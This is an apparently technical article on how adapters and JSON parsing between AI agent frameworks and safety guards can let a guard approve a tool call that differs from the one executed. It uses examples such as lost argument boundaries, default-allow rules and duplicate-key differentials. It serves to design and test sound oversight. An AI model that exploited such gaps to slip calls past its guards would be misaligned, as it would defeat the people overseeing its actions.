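# Normalization layers between AI agent frameworks and safety checks as an attack surface

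## What stands between an agent's tool call and the check that inspects it?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that acts on what the model writes. The model produces only text. To look up a flight or change a booking, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments, and other programs carry out the request. An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or LlamaIndex, is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Papers on coding agents also call this software a harness.

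A tool call can delete files or spend money, so some organisations use a guard, a component or person that allows or denies a call before it runs. The executor is the program that carries out the call. Frameworks write tool calls in different formats, so a guard that serves several frameworks usually inspects a copy of the call in one common format, the canonical schema. An adapter is the code that converts one framework's calls into that schema. Adapters, and the gateways and parsers that also help produce the copy, form the normalization layer. If this layer gets the copy wrong, the guard judges a different call from the one the executor would run.

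### A tool and its schema

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, provides a harmless example. Its airline agent books, changes and cancels reservations under a written policy, using Python functions that read and write a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Suppose the customer who made reservation 4WQ150, a round trip between Dallas and Los Angeles, asks the agent to cancel it. The tool for this is `cancel_reservation`, a name from the successor benchmark τ²-bench, whose tool list is reproduced in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

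The model knows about the tool because the developer has sent it a definition, which might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "description": "Cancel an existing reservation.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "reservation_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["reservation_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The definition is in JSON, a text format that represents data as named fields with values. Braces enclose an object (a group of fields), square brackets enclose a list, and quotation marks enclose a string of text. Parsing JSON means reading the text and building the data in memory, and serializing means writing the data back out as text. The tool's schema, under `parameters`, lists the arguments the tool takes, their types, and which ones a call must include.

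A schema mostly constrains the shape of a call. `cancel_reservation` needs one string, so the schema accepts a stranger's reservation number as readily as the customer's own. Some of the airline's other rules are enforced in the tool's code. For example, Yao and colleagues have the tool return an error if the agent pays with a payment method missing from the user's profile. Others, such as the baggage allowance for each class of membership, exist only in the written policy, and nothing in the software stops an agent that gets them wrong. A guard can catch these mistakes if it sees the call properly.

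### One cancellation in three formats

The native format of a call is the one in which a provider or protocol writes it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, has the model's request arrive as an item with a name and "JSON-encoded" arguments:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "arguments": "{\"reservation_id\":\"4WQ150\"}"
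}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string that contains JSON text, and the backslashes mark the inner quotation marks as part of the string. An application therefore has to parse twice, first the message and then the arguments. The sample programs in the guide parse the arguments with the JSON parser of whichever programming language they use.

In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the arguments are already an object, under the name `input`:

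```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "input": { "reservation_id": "4WQ150" }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, the programs that offer tools to them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* builds the call on JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program asks another to run a procedure:

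```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_reservation",
    "arguments": { "reservation_id": "4WQ150" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

All three messages request the same cancellation. A guard that looked for a top-level field named `arguments` would find a string in OpenAI's message and nothing in the other two, because Anthropic uses a different name and MCP puts the field one level down. OpenAI also offers custom tools, whose input is free text rather than JSON.

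### The path of the call

A single call often passes through these formats one after another. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a working demonstration with a bank-transfer tool. The framework, the gateway and the tool server run as separate processes. A gateway is a server that forwards messages between other programs, often after applying rules to them or logging them. In Caldeira's layout, messages pass through the gateway both between the framework and the model and between the framework and the tool server. The table follows the airline cancellation through a similar layout, with an adapter and a guard added.

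| Point on the path | What it parses | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | Text that names the tool and gives the arguments |
| Provider's API | The model's text | A message in the provider's native format |
| Gateway, model side | Some or all of that message | The same message, or one in another provider's format |
| Framework | The message, then the arguments string if there is one | An object in memory |
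| Adapter | The object in memory | The canonical call |
| Guard | The canonical call | A verdict |
| Framework, after approval | The object in memory again | An MCP message |
| Gateway, tool side | Enough of the MCP message to route it | The same message, sometimes with another tool name |
| Tool server and executor | The MCP message | A change in the reservations database |

Developers rarely see the model's raw text. OpenAI's open-weight models, for example, write in a format called harmony, which puts most function calls in a separate "commentary" channel. Companies that host these models behind an ordinary API must translate between that API and harmony, so a tool call has already been translated when it reaches the framework. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that translating the inputs poorly makes function calling worse.

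On the tool side, a gateway may have reason to alter the message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, does not require tool names to be unique across servers. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, so the specification advises proxies that combine servers to distinguish such tools, for example with a prefix. It also lets a tool's developer mark an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, a short field sent before the body of a web request, so that load balancers and firewalls can route the request without parsing the body. The call then carries two copies of the value, and the gateway may read one while the tool server reads the other.

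The developer does not always control the executor either. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own code, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The developer normally receives only the result of a server tool, so a guard inside the developer's framework cannot stop the call.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hop as a point where one side writes the call out and the receiving side parses it. The path in the airline example ends soon after the tool server matches the reservation number to a parameter of a Python function. A shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system which program to run) takes a longer path. Yang and colleagues count five hops: the framework serializes the arguments, a wrapper program passes them to a shell, the shell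 parses the command, the operating system hands the pieces to the target program, and that program parses them by its own rules. A guard that approves the command at the start therefore checks it before several more programs interpret it.

### Where guards read the call

Guards inspect the tool call at different points on this path, so they receive different versions of it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the provider's client library, the code an application uses to call the model. It intercepts the tool call in the model's response, sends the name and arguments to a separate server, and suspends the agent until the server returns allow, block or pending. Pending calls go to a human reviewer. The guard in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) acts later, after the framework has checked the call against its schema. It reduces the call to a subject,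 an action and a resource, which in the airline example might be the booking agent, "cancel" and reservation 4WQ150.

In *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, AWS recommends checks at the model, where constrained generation keeps the arguments within the schema, in the code that invokes the tool, and at the gateway, where rules can cap an amount of money or limit a date. Together they give better coverage than a single check, but they also mean that more programs parse the same call at different points.

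The guard may also be a person. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user the tool's inputs before sending them. The user then judges the call by what the screen displays, which is another translation of it.

### Why developers translate at all

Without a canonical schema, every guard needs a separate integration with every framework. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) describes a related problem in reporting agents' status, where connecting F frameworks to T tools takes F × T separate integrations but only F + T with a shared protocol. The same arithmetic applies to guards. AEGIS supports 14 frameworks, and if five guards each had to do so separately, their developers would write 70 integrations, compared with 19 under a common schema.

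A common format for agents' actions also lets administrators manage rules in one place. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations whose agents act through screens, programming interfaces and tools, each with its own place to set rules and collect logs. Its system converts all these actions into one kind of event and applies one set of rules to it. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings then covers both an agent that calls the airline's tool and one that clicks through the airline's website. Administrators can change the rule without changing either agent. To add a channel, a developer writes a hook that catches the action and a builder that produces the event.

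Chen and colleagues leave the original action in its own format. If the guard allows the action, the original goes to the executor as usual, so executors don't have to adopt the common schema. But the guard checks a derived copy, so the design is safe to the extent that the copy agrees with the original.

### Two conditions for a sound verdict

The canonical form must keep every distinction that the policy needs. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states this exactly for programs that monitor agents. Let H be the set of event histories that can occur, obs(h) what the monitor sees of a history h, and b(h) the correct answer for it, such as allow or deny. The monitor's view is sufficient if, for all h and h′ in H,

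obs(h) = obs(h′) implies b(h) = b(h′).

Ferrando proves that a monitor relying only on the view can be correct every time if and only if all histories that produce the same view have the same correct answer. If two histories produce the same view but need different answers, any such monitor gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. If there is no such pair, the monitor can return the one correct answer shared by all histories behind each view.

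Information loss occurs when an adapter turns two different native calls into the same canonical call, so the guard cannot tell them apart. For example, the airline's rule might be that an agent may cancel only the reservations of the customer it is serving. If the adapter recorded the tool's name but dropped the reservation number, a permitted cancellation would look identical to a forbidden one. Keeping the number is not enough, because none of the three native messages above contains the customer's identity, and the adapter has to add it from the session. A guard can deny every ambiguous call, but it will then turn away customers with legitimate requests, and Ferrando notes that this caution does not restore the lost distinction.

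The executor must also run the call that the guard read. Yang and colleagues write *a* for the action that the model's call denotes under the tool's description, and *rᵢ* for the action that the receiver at hop *i* parses. They say that the path *corresponds* if *rᵢ* = *a* at every hop, and they call the lowest *i* at which *rᵢ* differs from *a* the first divergence. They use the receiver's own parser to determine whether the action has changed, because different texts can denote the same action.

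A safety check needs the guard and the executor to work from the same call, even if that call contains an error. If a gateway garbles a reservation number before passing it to both, the customer is badly served, but the guard has still judged the call that runs. Let T be a faithful translation into the canonical schema, c the canonical call that the guard reads, and r the action that the executor carries out. The requirement is T(r) = c. If T also preserves every distinction that the policy needs, the correct verdict on c is also the correct verdict on r, so a guard with sound rules has judged the real action.

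The call that runs can differ from the call that was checked if a program rewrites it after the verdict. A parser differential, in which two programs accept the same bytes but read different content in them, can also cause a mismatch. JSON leaves enough choices open for this to happen.

Both conditions depend on the call reaching a guard that can stop it. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that an application makes outside their modified library, and Chen and colleagues exclude actions that bypass their hooks. Ferrando adds that an adapter that only reports an operation without holding it back cannot block it afterwards.

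### Why this attack surface is easy to miss

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed data into it or otherwise influence it. Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and text in them can steer the model. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted for this reason. An outsider who influences the model also influences the arguments of its tool calls, which pass through every parser in the table above. The outsider can therefore try to trigger a difference between how the guard and the executor read those arguments, even without direct access to the guard.

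Ordinary tests do not check for such disagreements. An adapter's developers give it a native cancellation and confirm that the output fits the canonical schema. The guard's developers test it on canonical calls with known verdicts. The airline's programmers send their tool server an MCP message and check the database. All of these tests can pass while the combined system fails, because none of them compares what the guard read with what the executor ran. The components often come from different companies, so no one may be responsible for making that comparison.

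Research on guards has tended to assume that the code handling a tool call works correctly. Yuan and colleagues count their interception library and server as trusted components, and Ferrando assumes correct adapters. The evaluation of AEGIS measured how many attacks and harmless calls it blocked and how much delay it added. A guard could do well on all these measures and still approve a call that changes on its way to the tool.

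Logs are little help in finding an altered call because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they record the call the model wrote and the result that came back, but not what each hop received in between. Benchmarks score the call the model selected, or the final state, on the assumption that the call ran as written. When a hop has altered the call, the failure looks like the model's mistake. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should test agent frameworks hop by hop, so that a correct call either runs as intended or is refused.

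## What is lost when different frameworks' calls are put into one schema?

A canonical call rarely holds everything in the native one. The programmer who writes an adapter decides which parts of a call get their own fields, which go into a general-purpose field, and which are dropped. Dropping a part does no harm unless a rule depends on it, but the people who write the rules may never have looked at the adapter.

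### How current systems build the canonical call

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gateway for Codex, Claude Code, Kimi CLI and Gemini CLI, four coding agents that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. An adapter for each agent turns its events into a CanonicalEvent, with an event identifier, a session identifier, a tool name and a general payload. Anything specific to one agent goes into a separate field called `framework_meta`. This keeps the information, but a rule meant for all four agents can't rely on it because the field's contents differ from agent to agent.

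Before evaluating an event, the gateway reduces it further to an "effect envelope", which records the capability requested, the target, the scope, the role of any file involved and the source of the evidence. An agent can often reach the same result through a shell command, a helper script or a built-in tool, and all of these should produce the same envelope. This merging is deliberate, because it lets the gateway detect when the agent repeats a denied request in another form.

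OpenAgentFlow, the system by Chen and colleagues, uses an event with nine parts. The table fills them in for the cancellation of reservation 4WQ150.

| Part | Meaning | Value for the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Session | The conversation with this customer |
| *a* | Agent | The booking agent |
| *c* | Execution channel | Tool backend |
| *τ* | Type of action | Tool call |
| *o* | Target | `cancel_reservation` |
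| *p* | Payload | The reservation number, 4WQ150 |
| *π* | Provenance, or where the data came from | An earlier lookup of the customer's bookings |
| *m* | Auxiliary context | The identity of the customer |
| *t* | Time | When the agent requested the action |

The payload can carry the arguments unchanged, and the auxiliary context can hold the customer's identity if the event builder puts it there. The event does not preserve the layout of the native message.

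OpenAgentFlow also ignores differences in case, spacing and phone number punctuation when it compares payloads, so it can recognise a private number that an agent has copied in another style. In a test of 300 cases, the system missed 8 of the 172 actions it should have blocked and blocked 10 of the 128 it should have allowed. Chen and colleagues found most of these errors in cases they had deliberately made hard, where a private value was disguised or a harmless identifier resembled a protected one. Loose comparison can therefore fail to match a disguised private value and can also wrongly match a harmless one.

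*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) keeps much less of the call. The system monitors groups of agents that pass work to one another. Each event it records contains an identifier, the actor, the event type, summaries of the input and output, a capability, the target resource and the time. It uses only five capabilities: `retrieve`, `write`, `send`, `exec` for running code, and `control` for changing the agents' plan or the routing of work between them. Writing, deleting and overwriting all count as `write`. Cancelling reservation 4WQ150 and adding a suitcase to it would therefore have the same capability and target, and only the summaries could distinguish them.

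SafeFlow's rules mostly concern where information may flow, such as whether an email may include the contents of a secret file. Five capabilities may be enough for that. Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average share of successful attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. An airline's refund rules would need finer distinctions. *AIRGuard* (2026) similarly replaces each framework's tool name with a label from a fixed list, then adds the target, the expected effect and the resource that most influenced the agent to propose the action.

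*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what an agent did after it has acted, so it is not a guard, but it has to translate calls from five frameworks. It extracts the arguments in two stages. An adapter first copies them from wherever the framework puts them to a standard place, and shared code then strips off the wrapper. In Goose, one of the five frameworks, a file path moves from `params.arguments.path` to `payload.arguments.path` and then to `payload.path`, while its value stays the same.

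The adapter's author has to declare that `filename` in one framework means the same as `path` in another, because the shared code does not infer it. The adapter also has to supply an identifier that matches each result to its request. Three of the frameworks provide one. For the other two, the adapter generates it, so the match is only as reliable as the adapter's bookkeeping.

Ying and colleagues checked the system's output against human annotations in 120 cases. The system found 91.5% of the security-relevant arguments the annotators had listed, and 92.5% of the arguments it reported were correct. Some errors may come from choosing the wrong call to report on rather than translating it badly, so the figures don't measure the adapters alone.

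Ferrando's common format standardises the least. It fixes an envelope that gives an event's source, kind, time, stage (such as before or after the operation) and, where available, task. The payload is an open set of named fields holding whatever data the source exposes. Each monitor then receives its own view of the event. One function selects the fields the monitor may see, and another converts them into the monitor's input.

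This approach loses less information in the shared step, but the application's developer has to write more. In Ferrando's example application, the view for one monitor named 17 fields to include and 4 to exclude, and the code that converted them was 57 lines long. His software checks that the configuration is well formed, but not that the view contains what the rule needs or that the adapters are correct.

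### When merging two calls is a mistake

Ferrando's condition for a guard that can always be right carries over to an adapter and a single call. Let N be the translation that the adapters actually perform, mistakes included, and let V(r) be the verdict that a native call r deserves under the policy, given the session in which the agent makes it. The condition is then that, for any two native calls r₁ and r₂,

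N(r₁) = N(r₂) implies V(r₁) = V(r₂).

If a policy treats every change to a booking alike, an adapter can safely record them all as `write`. If the policy lets the agent add suitcases but not cancel, the same adapter erases the distinction the guard needs to enforce it, and no improvement to the guard will help.

A translation that is good enough today can therefore fail when the policy changes. OpenAgentFlow's administrators can add a rule after deployment only if it uses information the event already contains. Ferrando writes that in his own system, a rule about existing fields needs only a new monitor, but a new kind of observation may require changing the adapter. Dai and colleagues also describe a larger set of risk labels that includes financial transfers. The rule for a transfer checks the receiving account and the amount, so an adapter that had reduced the transfer to "send" and a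 target could not support it.

The condition holds for every policy if the translation is reversible, meaning that some program D can rebuild the native call from the canonical one, so that D(N(r)) = r for every r. If N(r₁) = N(r₂), applying D to both sides gives r₁ = r₂, so two different calls never share a canonical form. Developers can test for reversibility by translating calls into the schema and back and comparing the results with the originals. A schema that stores the complete native arguments passes this test for arguments, but this helps only if the guard reads them rather than a summary.

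When a translation step gives two different calls the same output, later steps can't recover the difference. If a gateway applies a translation f and an adapter then applies g, any two calls with f(r₁) = f(r₂) also have g(f(r₁)) = g(f(r₂)). A more capable model in the guard would therefore still receive identical input for both calls, and so would a second guard placed after the first.

In a small demonstration by Ferrando, an agent built with the framework LangGraph had to get approval for an incident before reporting it through an MCP tool. Seven scripted runs contained eight requests to send a report, six of which broke a rule. With the full record, the two monitors blocked all six and allowed the other two.

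He then erased the field that tied each event to its incident. The monitors let one forbidden report through, because an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report for A. In a third version, the monitor responsible for approvals received only the MCP events. It missed the approvals, which took place inside LangGraph, and the system blocked both legitimate reports. The runs were designed to show these effects and don't measure how often such losses occur in practice.

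Dropping whole events can also change what a rule means. Another of Ferrando's rules requires an approval to be no more than six steps old, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. If the adapter filters out routine diagnostic events as irrelevant, the monitor counts fewer steps between the approval and the action and can accept an expired approval.

### Sixteen commands in one string

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) contains the clearest published case of information loss in an adapter. CATP checks calls from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, before they run, and produces signed receipts of its decisions. Its canonical action contains the agent's name, the phase (before or after execution), the tool name, the structured input and, optionally, session details.

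CATP's adapter for Codex lost the boundaries between a program's arguments. An operating system starts a program with a list of strings, each of which is one argument and may contain spaces. The adapter joined the list into a single string with spaces between the items, so a space in the result could be part of an argument or a boundary between two.

Take the string `git commit -m fix bug`, a command for the version-control program git. It has four spaces, and each was either a boundary between arguments or a character inside one. That makes 2⁴ = 16 lists that give this one string. Two of them are:

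```json
["git", "commit", "-m", "fix bug"]
["git", "commit", "-m", "fix", "bug"]
```

The option `-m` takes the next argument as a message describing the change. With the first list, Git therefore commits the changes the programmer has staged, or marked for inclusion, with the message "fix bug". With the second list, the message is just "fix". Git treats "bug" as the name of a file and commits that file's current contents, whether or not they were staged.

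Suppose a team lets its agent commit only changes that a reviewer has staged. The first command is allowed and the second is forbidden, but N gives the same string for both, so the guard must get one of them wrong.

Most of the sixteen lists are of no practical use. One, for example, has the whole string as its only item, to be run as a program name. But two lists are enough to break the condition, and the number of possible lists doubles with each additional space. A commit command with a ten-word message has 12 spaces and 4,096 possible lists.

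Zhou tested the real adapter with two argument lists for `printf`, a program that prints text. One list had an argument containing a space, and the other had the same letters as two separate arguments. The adapter produced identical canonical actions. CATP computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the canonical action, called a commitment, and stores it with the decision, so the commitments were identical too. When Zhou ran `printf` directly with each list, it printed different text.

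The fingerprinting worked as designed, since it received the same input twice. Zhou found the problem in both released versions he tested, although the later one fixed other faults in how CATP verifies its receipts. An adapter can avoid the problem by keeping the arguments as a list, or by quoting each one so that a parser can recover the boundaries.

Zhou built the two requests by hand. He did not show an exploit or establish that the current version of Codex would send the adapter a command in this form. The finding is about how the adapter handles such a list. It would become a security problem if an agent produced such lists and a policy depended on the difference.

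### Rules that fail to match

A rule can also fail because the canonical call has a shape that the rule's author didn't expect. Zhou sent nine kinds of payload through both adapters, and all 18 results matched his predictions from the source code. Three of the nine kinds led to different outcomes for the two coding agents under the same policy.

CATP checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. It blocks plainly malformed messages, such as those with no tool name or no input. But when a well-formed message has an unfamiliar shape, the rule that should have blocked it doesn't match, so CATP allows the call by default.

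One mismatch involved data types. Some of CATP's rules look for a pattern in the text of a command, so they expect a string. When the command arrived as a list, the Claude Code adapter passed the list on unchanged, the rule did not match, and CATP allowed a destructive command. The Codex adapter joined the list into a string, which let the rule match but lost the boundaries between arguments. Rules that can read lists could match the command and keep those boundaries. The gap is latent for now because Claude Code sends its shell commands as strings in practice.

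Another mismatch was that only one agent's tool for writing files has a field for the file's path, which a rule can use to forbid writing to a certain folder. The other agent sends a patch, a block of text that describes changes to one or more files and includes their paths. The guard gets no path field, so the folder rule never applies. The adapter could extract the paths from the patch, or the guard could deny any file edit whose path it can't find.

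In the remaining case, the message named one phase of the call while CATP was handling another. One adapter rejected the message and the other ignored the mismatch.

Tool names also cause problems. CATP keeps the names each agent uses so that its records match what the agent exposed. As a result, a rule written for one agent's tool may not apply to the equivalent tool in the other. When Zhou ran the real programs, he found that Codex reported both shell commands and file edits as `Bash`, because it made the edits through the shell. His hand-made test messages had used separate names, so a policy developed on them could have had a rule for file edits that never matched a real edit.

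Replacing tool names with capability labels, as SafeFlow and AIRGuard do, avoids duplicate rules. But someone still has to assign each tool a label, and a mapping based on the name alone would have classed those file edits as running code.

The default verdict determines how much harm a mismatch does. If the model that labels requests in Dai and colleagues' system returns a label outside the fixed list, the system holds any related irreversible action until that action has a recognised label and explicit grounds for release. Under that default, a schema mistake mostly blocks legitimate work, and users will complain. If the default is to allow, people may not notice the mistake until something goes wrong.

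A strict default can't help with a call that never reaches the guard. CATP's guarantee covers only events that its adapters convert into a canonical action. In OpenAgentFlow's trial on an Android emulator, 2 of 100 runs left no usable record, and Chen and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. Ferrando's LangGraph adapter can hold back calls to the tools it wraps, but it does not control every internal change to the agent's state, and it receives no events from code that contacts a model provider directly. Zhou also found that Codex sent no event after one permitted file edit was executed. The guard had checked that edit beforehand, so the missing event affected only the record.

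### Adapters that add or repair arguments

Some adapters also add content to a call. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of defects in agents that operate graphical interfaces, examines the step between a readable call and the program that runs it, where the adapter fills in default values, rewrites arguments and replaces placeholders with real values. If this step changes what an argument means, a call can fit the tool's schema and still perform the wrong operation. In one web-automation agent, the adapter forwarded a call that still contained placeholder text when it should have returned an error.

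When an adapter fills in missing arguments, whether a guard can check them depends on when it reads the call. Suppose a hotel-booking tool has an optional number of nights, and the adapter inserts 7 when the model leaves it out. A guard can apply a three-night limit only if it reads the call after this step, because before then the call contains no number of nights.

Automatic repair goes further, because it changes an invalid call. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system for small language models, which often omit required arguments or supply the wrong type. A validator compares the arguments with the tool's schema. If they don't fit, the system tries to repair them within a fixed number of attempts. If simpler repairs fail, it can use a language model to rewrite the arguments based on the error message.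 The validator checks the repaired call before it runs.

This spares the agent a series of confusing error messages. But the validator tests the form of the call, and as the airline example showed, a schema accepts any string as a reservation number. If a customer has two bookings and the model's call to cancel one omits the reservation number, a repair that inserts either number makes the call valid but may cancel the wrong trip.

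Some repairs require more guesswork than others. Converting the text "3" to the number 3 is unlikely to introduce an error, but filling in a missing reservation number means guessing which reservation the customer wants to cancel. A guard that runs before this repair checks a different call from the one executed, while a guard that runs afterwards receives what looks like an ordinary cancellation, with no sign that software supplied the number. The guard needs both the repaired call and a record of what changed, but none of the canonical schemas described above has a dedicated field for that record.

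Yang and colleagues take the opposite approach, with a tool that rejects any call it can't deliver as written and leaves the model to try again. This requires an extra attempt, but the model chooses the new arguments, and the guard can check them in the usual way.

### The case for a shared schema

The designers of these systems know that a common schema leaves things out, but they argue that separate guards are worse. Wang and colleagues say that a gateway developers must rebuild for every framework isn't really one gateway. Its versions would come to differ, and an agent could do in one framework what the rules forbid in another. With a shared schema, a new framework needs only an adapter to come under all the existing rules.

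A shared record also lets a guard connect actions by different agents. Chen and colleagues give the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent that emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary on its own, but a guard that monitors all three agents can identify the payroll figures in the outgoing email.

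The paper's experiments give this argument some support. OpenAgentFlow was right in 94% of the 300 cases mentioned above. AgentSpec, an existing rule-based guard, was right in 93% when given a normalized record of the whole session. A text classifier given only the current action was right in 87%, and a checker designed for single actions on a phone screen in 55%. AgentSpec's close result suggests that much of the accuracy came from the shared record, whichever guard used it. But 158 of the 300 cases involved data leaking from one app or tool to another, which favours any guard with access to the session history.

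When Wang and colleagues turned off their gateway's memory of denied requests, the share of successful attacks on a set of 60 cases rose from 12.7% to 19.3%. That memory depends on treating different calls with the same effect as equivalent, so in this case deliberately discarding detail made the system safer.

Neither group compared a shared schema with carefully maintained separate guards that enforced the same rules, so the size of the advantage is unknown. In Zhou's tests, both adapters fed the same rule engine, but the same rules gave different results, which casts doubt on the idea that a new framework simply inherits the existing policy. Someone who adds a framework has to check each rule against the calls the new adapter actually produces.

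On the other hand, a separate guard also has to interpret native calls, and it can lose information in the same ways. Separate guards also need many more integrations, whereas a correction to a shared adapter reaches every guard at once. But if the shared adapter misreads a call, every guard behind it would approve the same wrong copy. Guards with separate integrations might disagree about the call, which would reveal that one of them had misread it.

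A schema can keep both the common labels and the complete native arguments. A rule against sending secrets outside the company could use the label `send` for every framework, and a rule about which files an agent may commit could read the native arguments. Rules that read native arguments would be specific to a framework, so administrators would have to maintain several versions of them. The guard would also have to parse those arguments the same way the executor does.

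## Why do two programs read the same message differently?

Most tool calls are sent as JSON, whose rules are stricter about which texts are valid than about what a valid text means. The Internet standard for JSON is RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). In such standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY a free choice. Wherever RFC 8259 uses SHOULD or MAY, two programs can both comply and still behave differently. Bray points out many of these places and describes the texts that all programs will read the same way.

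### Repeated names

The names in a JSON object SHOULD be unique, which ensures that every program agrees on which value belongs to which name. Bray warns that the result is unpredictable when a name appears more than once. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair. A guard and an executor can therefore act on different values without either breaking the rules.

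JSON also has a second standard, *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript. As the blogger alexwlchan points out, it neither requires nor recommends unique names and leaves the matter to each program. The two standards are supposed to describe the same grammar. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) includes a complaint that they contradict each other on this point, but a reviewer rejected it a day after it was submitted.

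Programs have long differed in how they handle repeated names in JSON. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) wrote that unique names would be mandatory in a perfect world, but that making this change wasn't possible. He proposed that parsers should reject repeated names and, if they didn't, must keep the last value. Another participant objected that keeping the last value would let one person overwrite another's data. Four years later, RFC 8259 described the different behaviors of existing programs without choosing between them.

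### Letter case

In JSON, names that differ only in letter case are different names. Bray recommends comparing names one character code at a time, because programs that do so always agree on whether two names match.

Many programs then pass the JSON object to a typed decoder, a step that the standard doesn't cover. The decoder copies the object into a structure that the programmer has declared, matching each name in the text to a declared field. Some decoders require an exact match, while others ignore letter case to accept different naming styles. If the executor's decoder ignores case and the guard's does not, the guard may miss a field that the executor uses. A decoder that ignores case can also match two different names to one field, which creates the same problem as a repeated name.

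MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a similar mismatch outside JSON. Programmers moved code for serving web pages from Unix, where file names are case-sensitive, to Windows, where they are not. The part of the code that recognised file types was still case-sensitive, so visitors could obtain the source code of some pages. Ignoring case when recognising file types, as Windows does with file names, would have prevented this.

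### Large numbers

JSON's grammar sets no limit on the length of a number, but programs may limit the range and precision they accept. Many store numbers in double precision, a 64-bit format that most programming languages support. This format holds a number as 53 significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two.

Every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992, fits into 53 digits. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, whole numbers need 54 digits, so the format can hold only those whose last binary digit is 0, the even numbers. The number 9007199254740993 is odd, and it lies exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can hold:

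| Candidate | Half of it, which the 53 digits store | Last binary digit stored |
|---|---|---|
| 9007199254740992 | 4503599627370496 | 0 |
| 9007199254740994 | 4503599627370497 | 1 |

When a number is exactly halfway between two values that double precision can store, the usual rule rounds it to the one whose last bit is 0. A program that reads 9007199254740993 into double precision therefore stores 9007199254740992, normally without an error message.

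Suppose an airline used booking numbers this large. A guard that stored whole numbers exactly would check booking 9007199254740993, but an executor that used double precision would round the number and cancel booking 9007199254740992. The airline in τ-bench avoids the problem because its reservation numbers are strings.

According to Bray, programs using double precision agree exactly on whole numbers from −2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ − 1. The format can also hold 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to the same value, so a stored 2⁵³ could have come from either number in the text.

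### What a schema leaves open

Tool schemas are written in JSON Schema. *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) defines the 2020-12 version, which MCP adopted in full with its July 2026 release, according to Caldeira. A validator can't be relied on to catch the mismatches above. Wright and colleagues leave a validator's behaviour on repeated names undefined. They treat numbers as having unlimited precision, but warn that some parsers can't represent them all. If a parser has already rounded a number or discarded a value, the validator never receives the original.

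The schema language also leaves some choices open, including how to treat undeclared fields, which a call contains but the schema doesn't mention. These fields pass validation unless the schema forbids them, because data can fail only the rules that a schema contains. A test suite in the Go programming language's source repository includes a case for this default. The definition of `cancel_reservation` shown earlier forbids extra fields with `"additionalProperties": false`. Without that line, a call with an extra field could pass validation, and one program could then ignore the field, another could forward it, and a third could act on it. A guard that inspected only the declared fields would miss an extra field that the tool's code used.

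Default values cause a different kind of disagreement. A schema can give a `default` for an argument, but according to the documentation for the validator library json-everything, this has no effect on validation. The validator reports the value, and the application can then insert it or not. Wright and colleagues describe a schema that supplies two defaults for the same setting, one in a reusable definition and one at the place of use. The programmer and the schema's author might agree to use the more specific one, but another application could reasonably treat the conflict as an error. The tool's code may also contain its own default, which the standard doesn't require to match the schema's.

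The meaning of a schema can also depend on the version of the language. A schema should name its version under `$schema`, and if it doesn't, validators may handle it differently. The versions differ a good deal. Validation in *Classical* JSON Schema gave only a yes-or-no answer. In the 2019-09 version, the validator also had to track which fields it had already evaluated, so that the new keyword `unevaluatedProperties` could forbid the rest, as *Elimination of annotation dependencies in validation for Modern JSON Schema* (2025) explains. The next version redesigned the keywords for lists, according to JSON Schema's *2020-12 Release Notes*.

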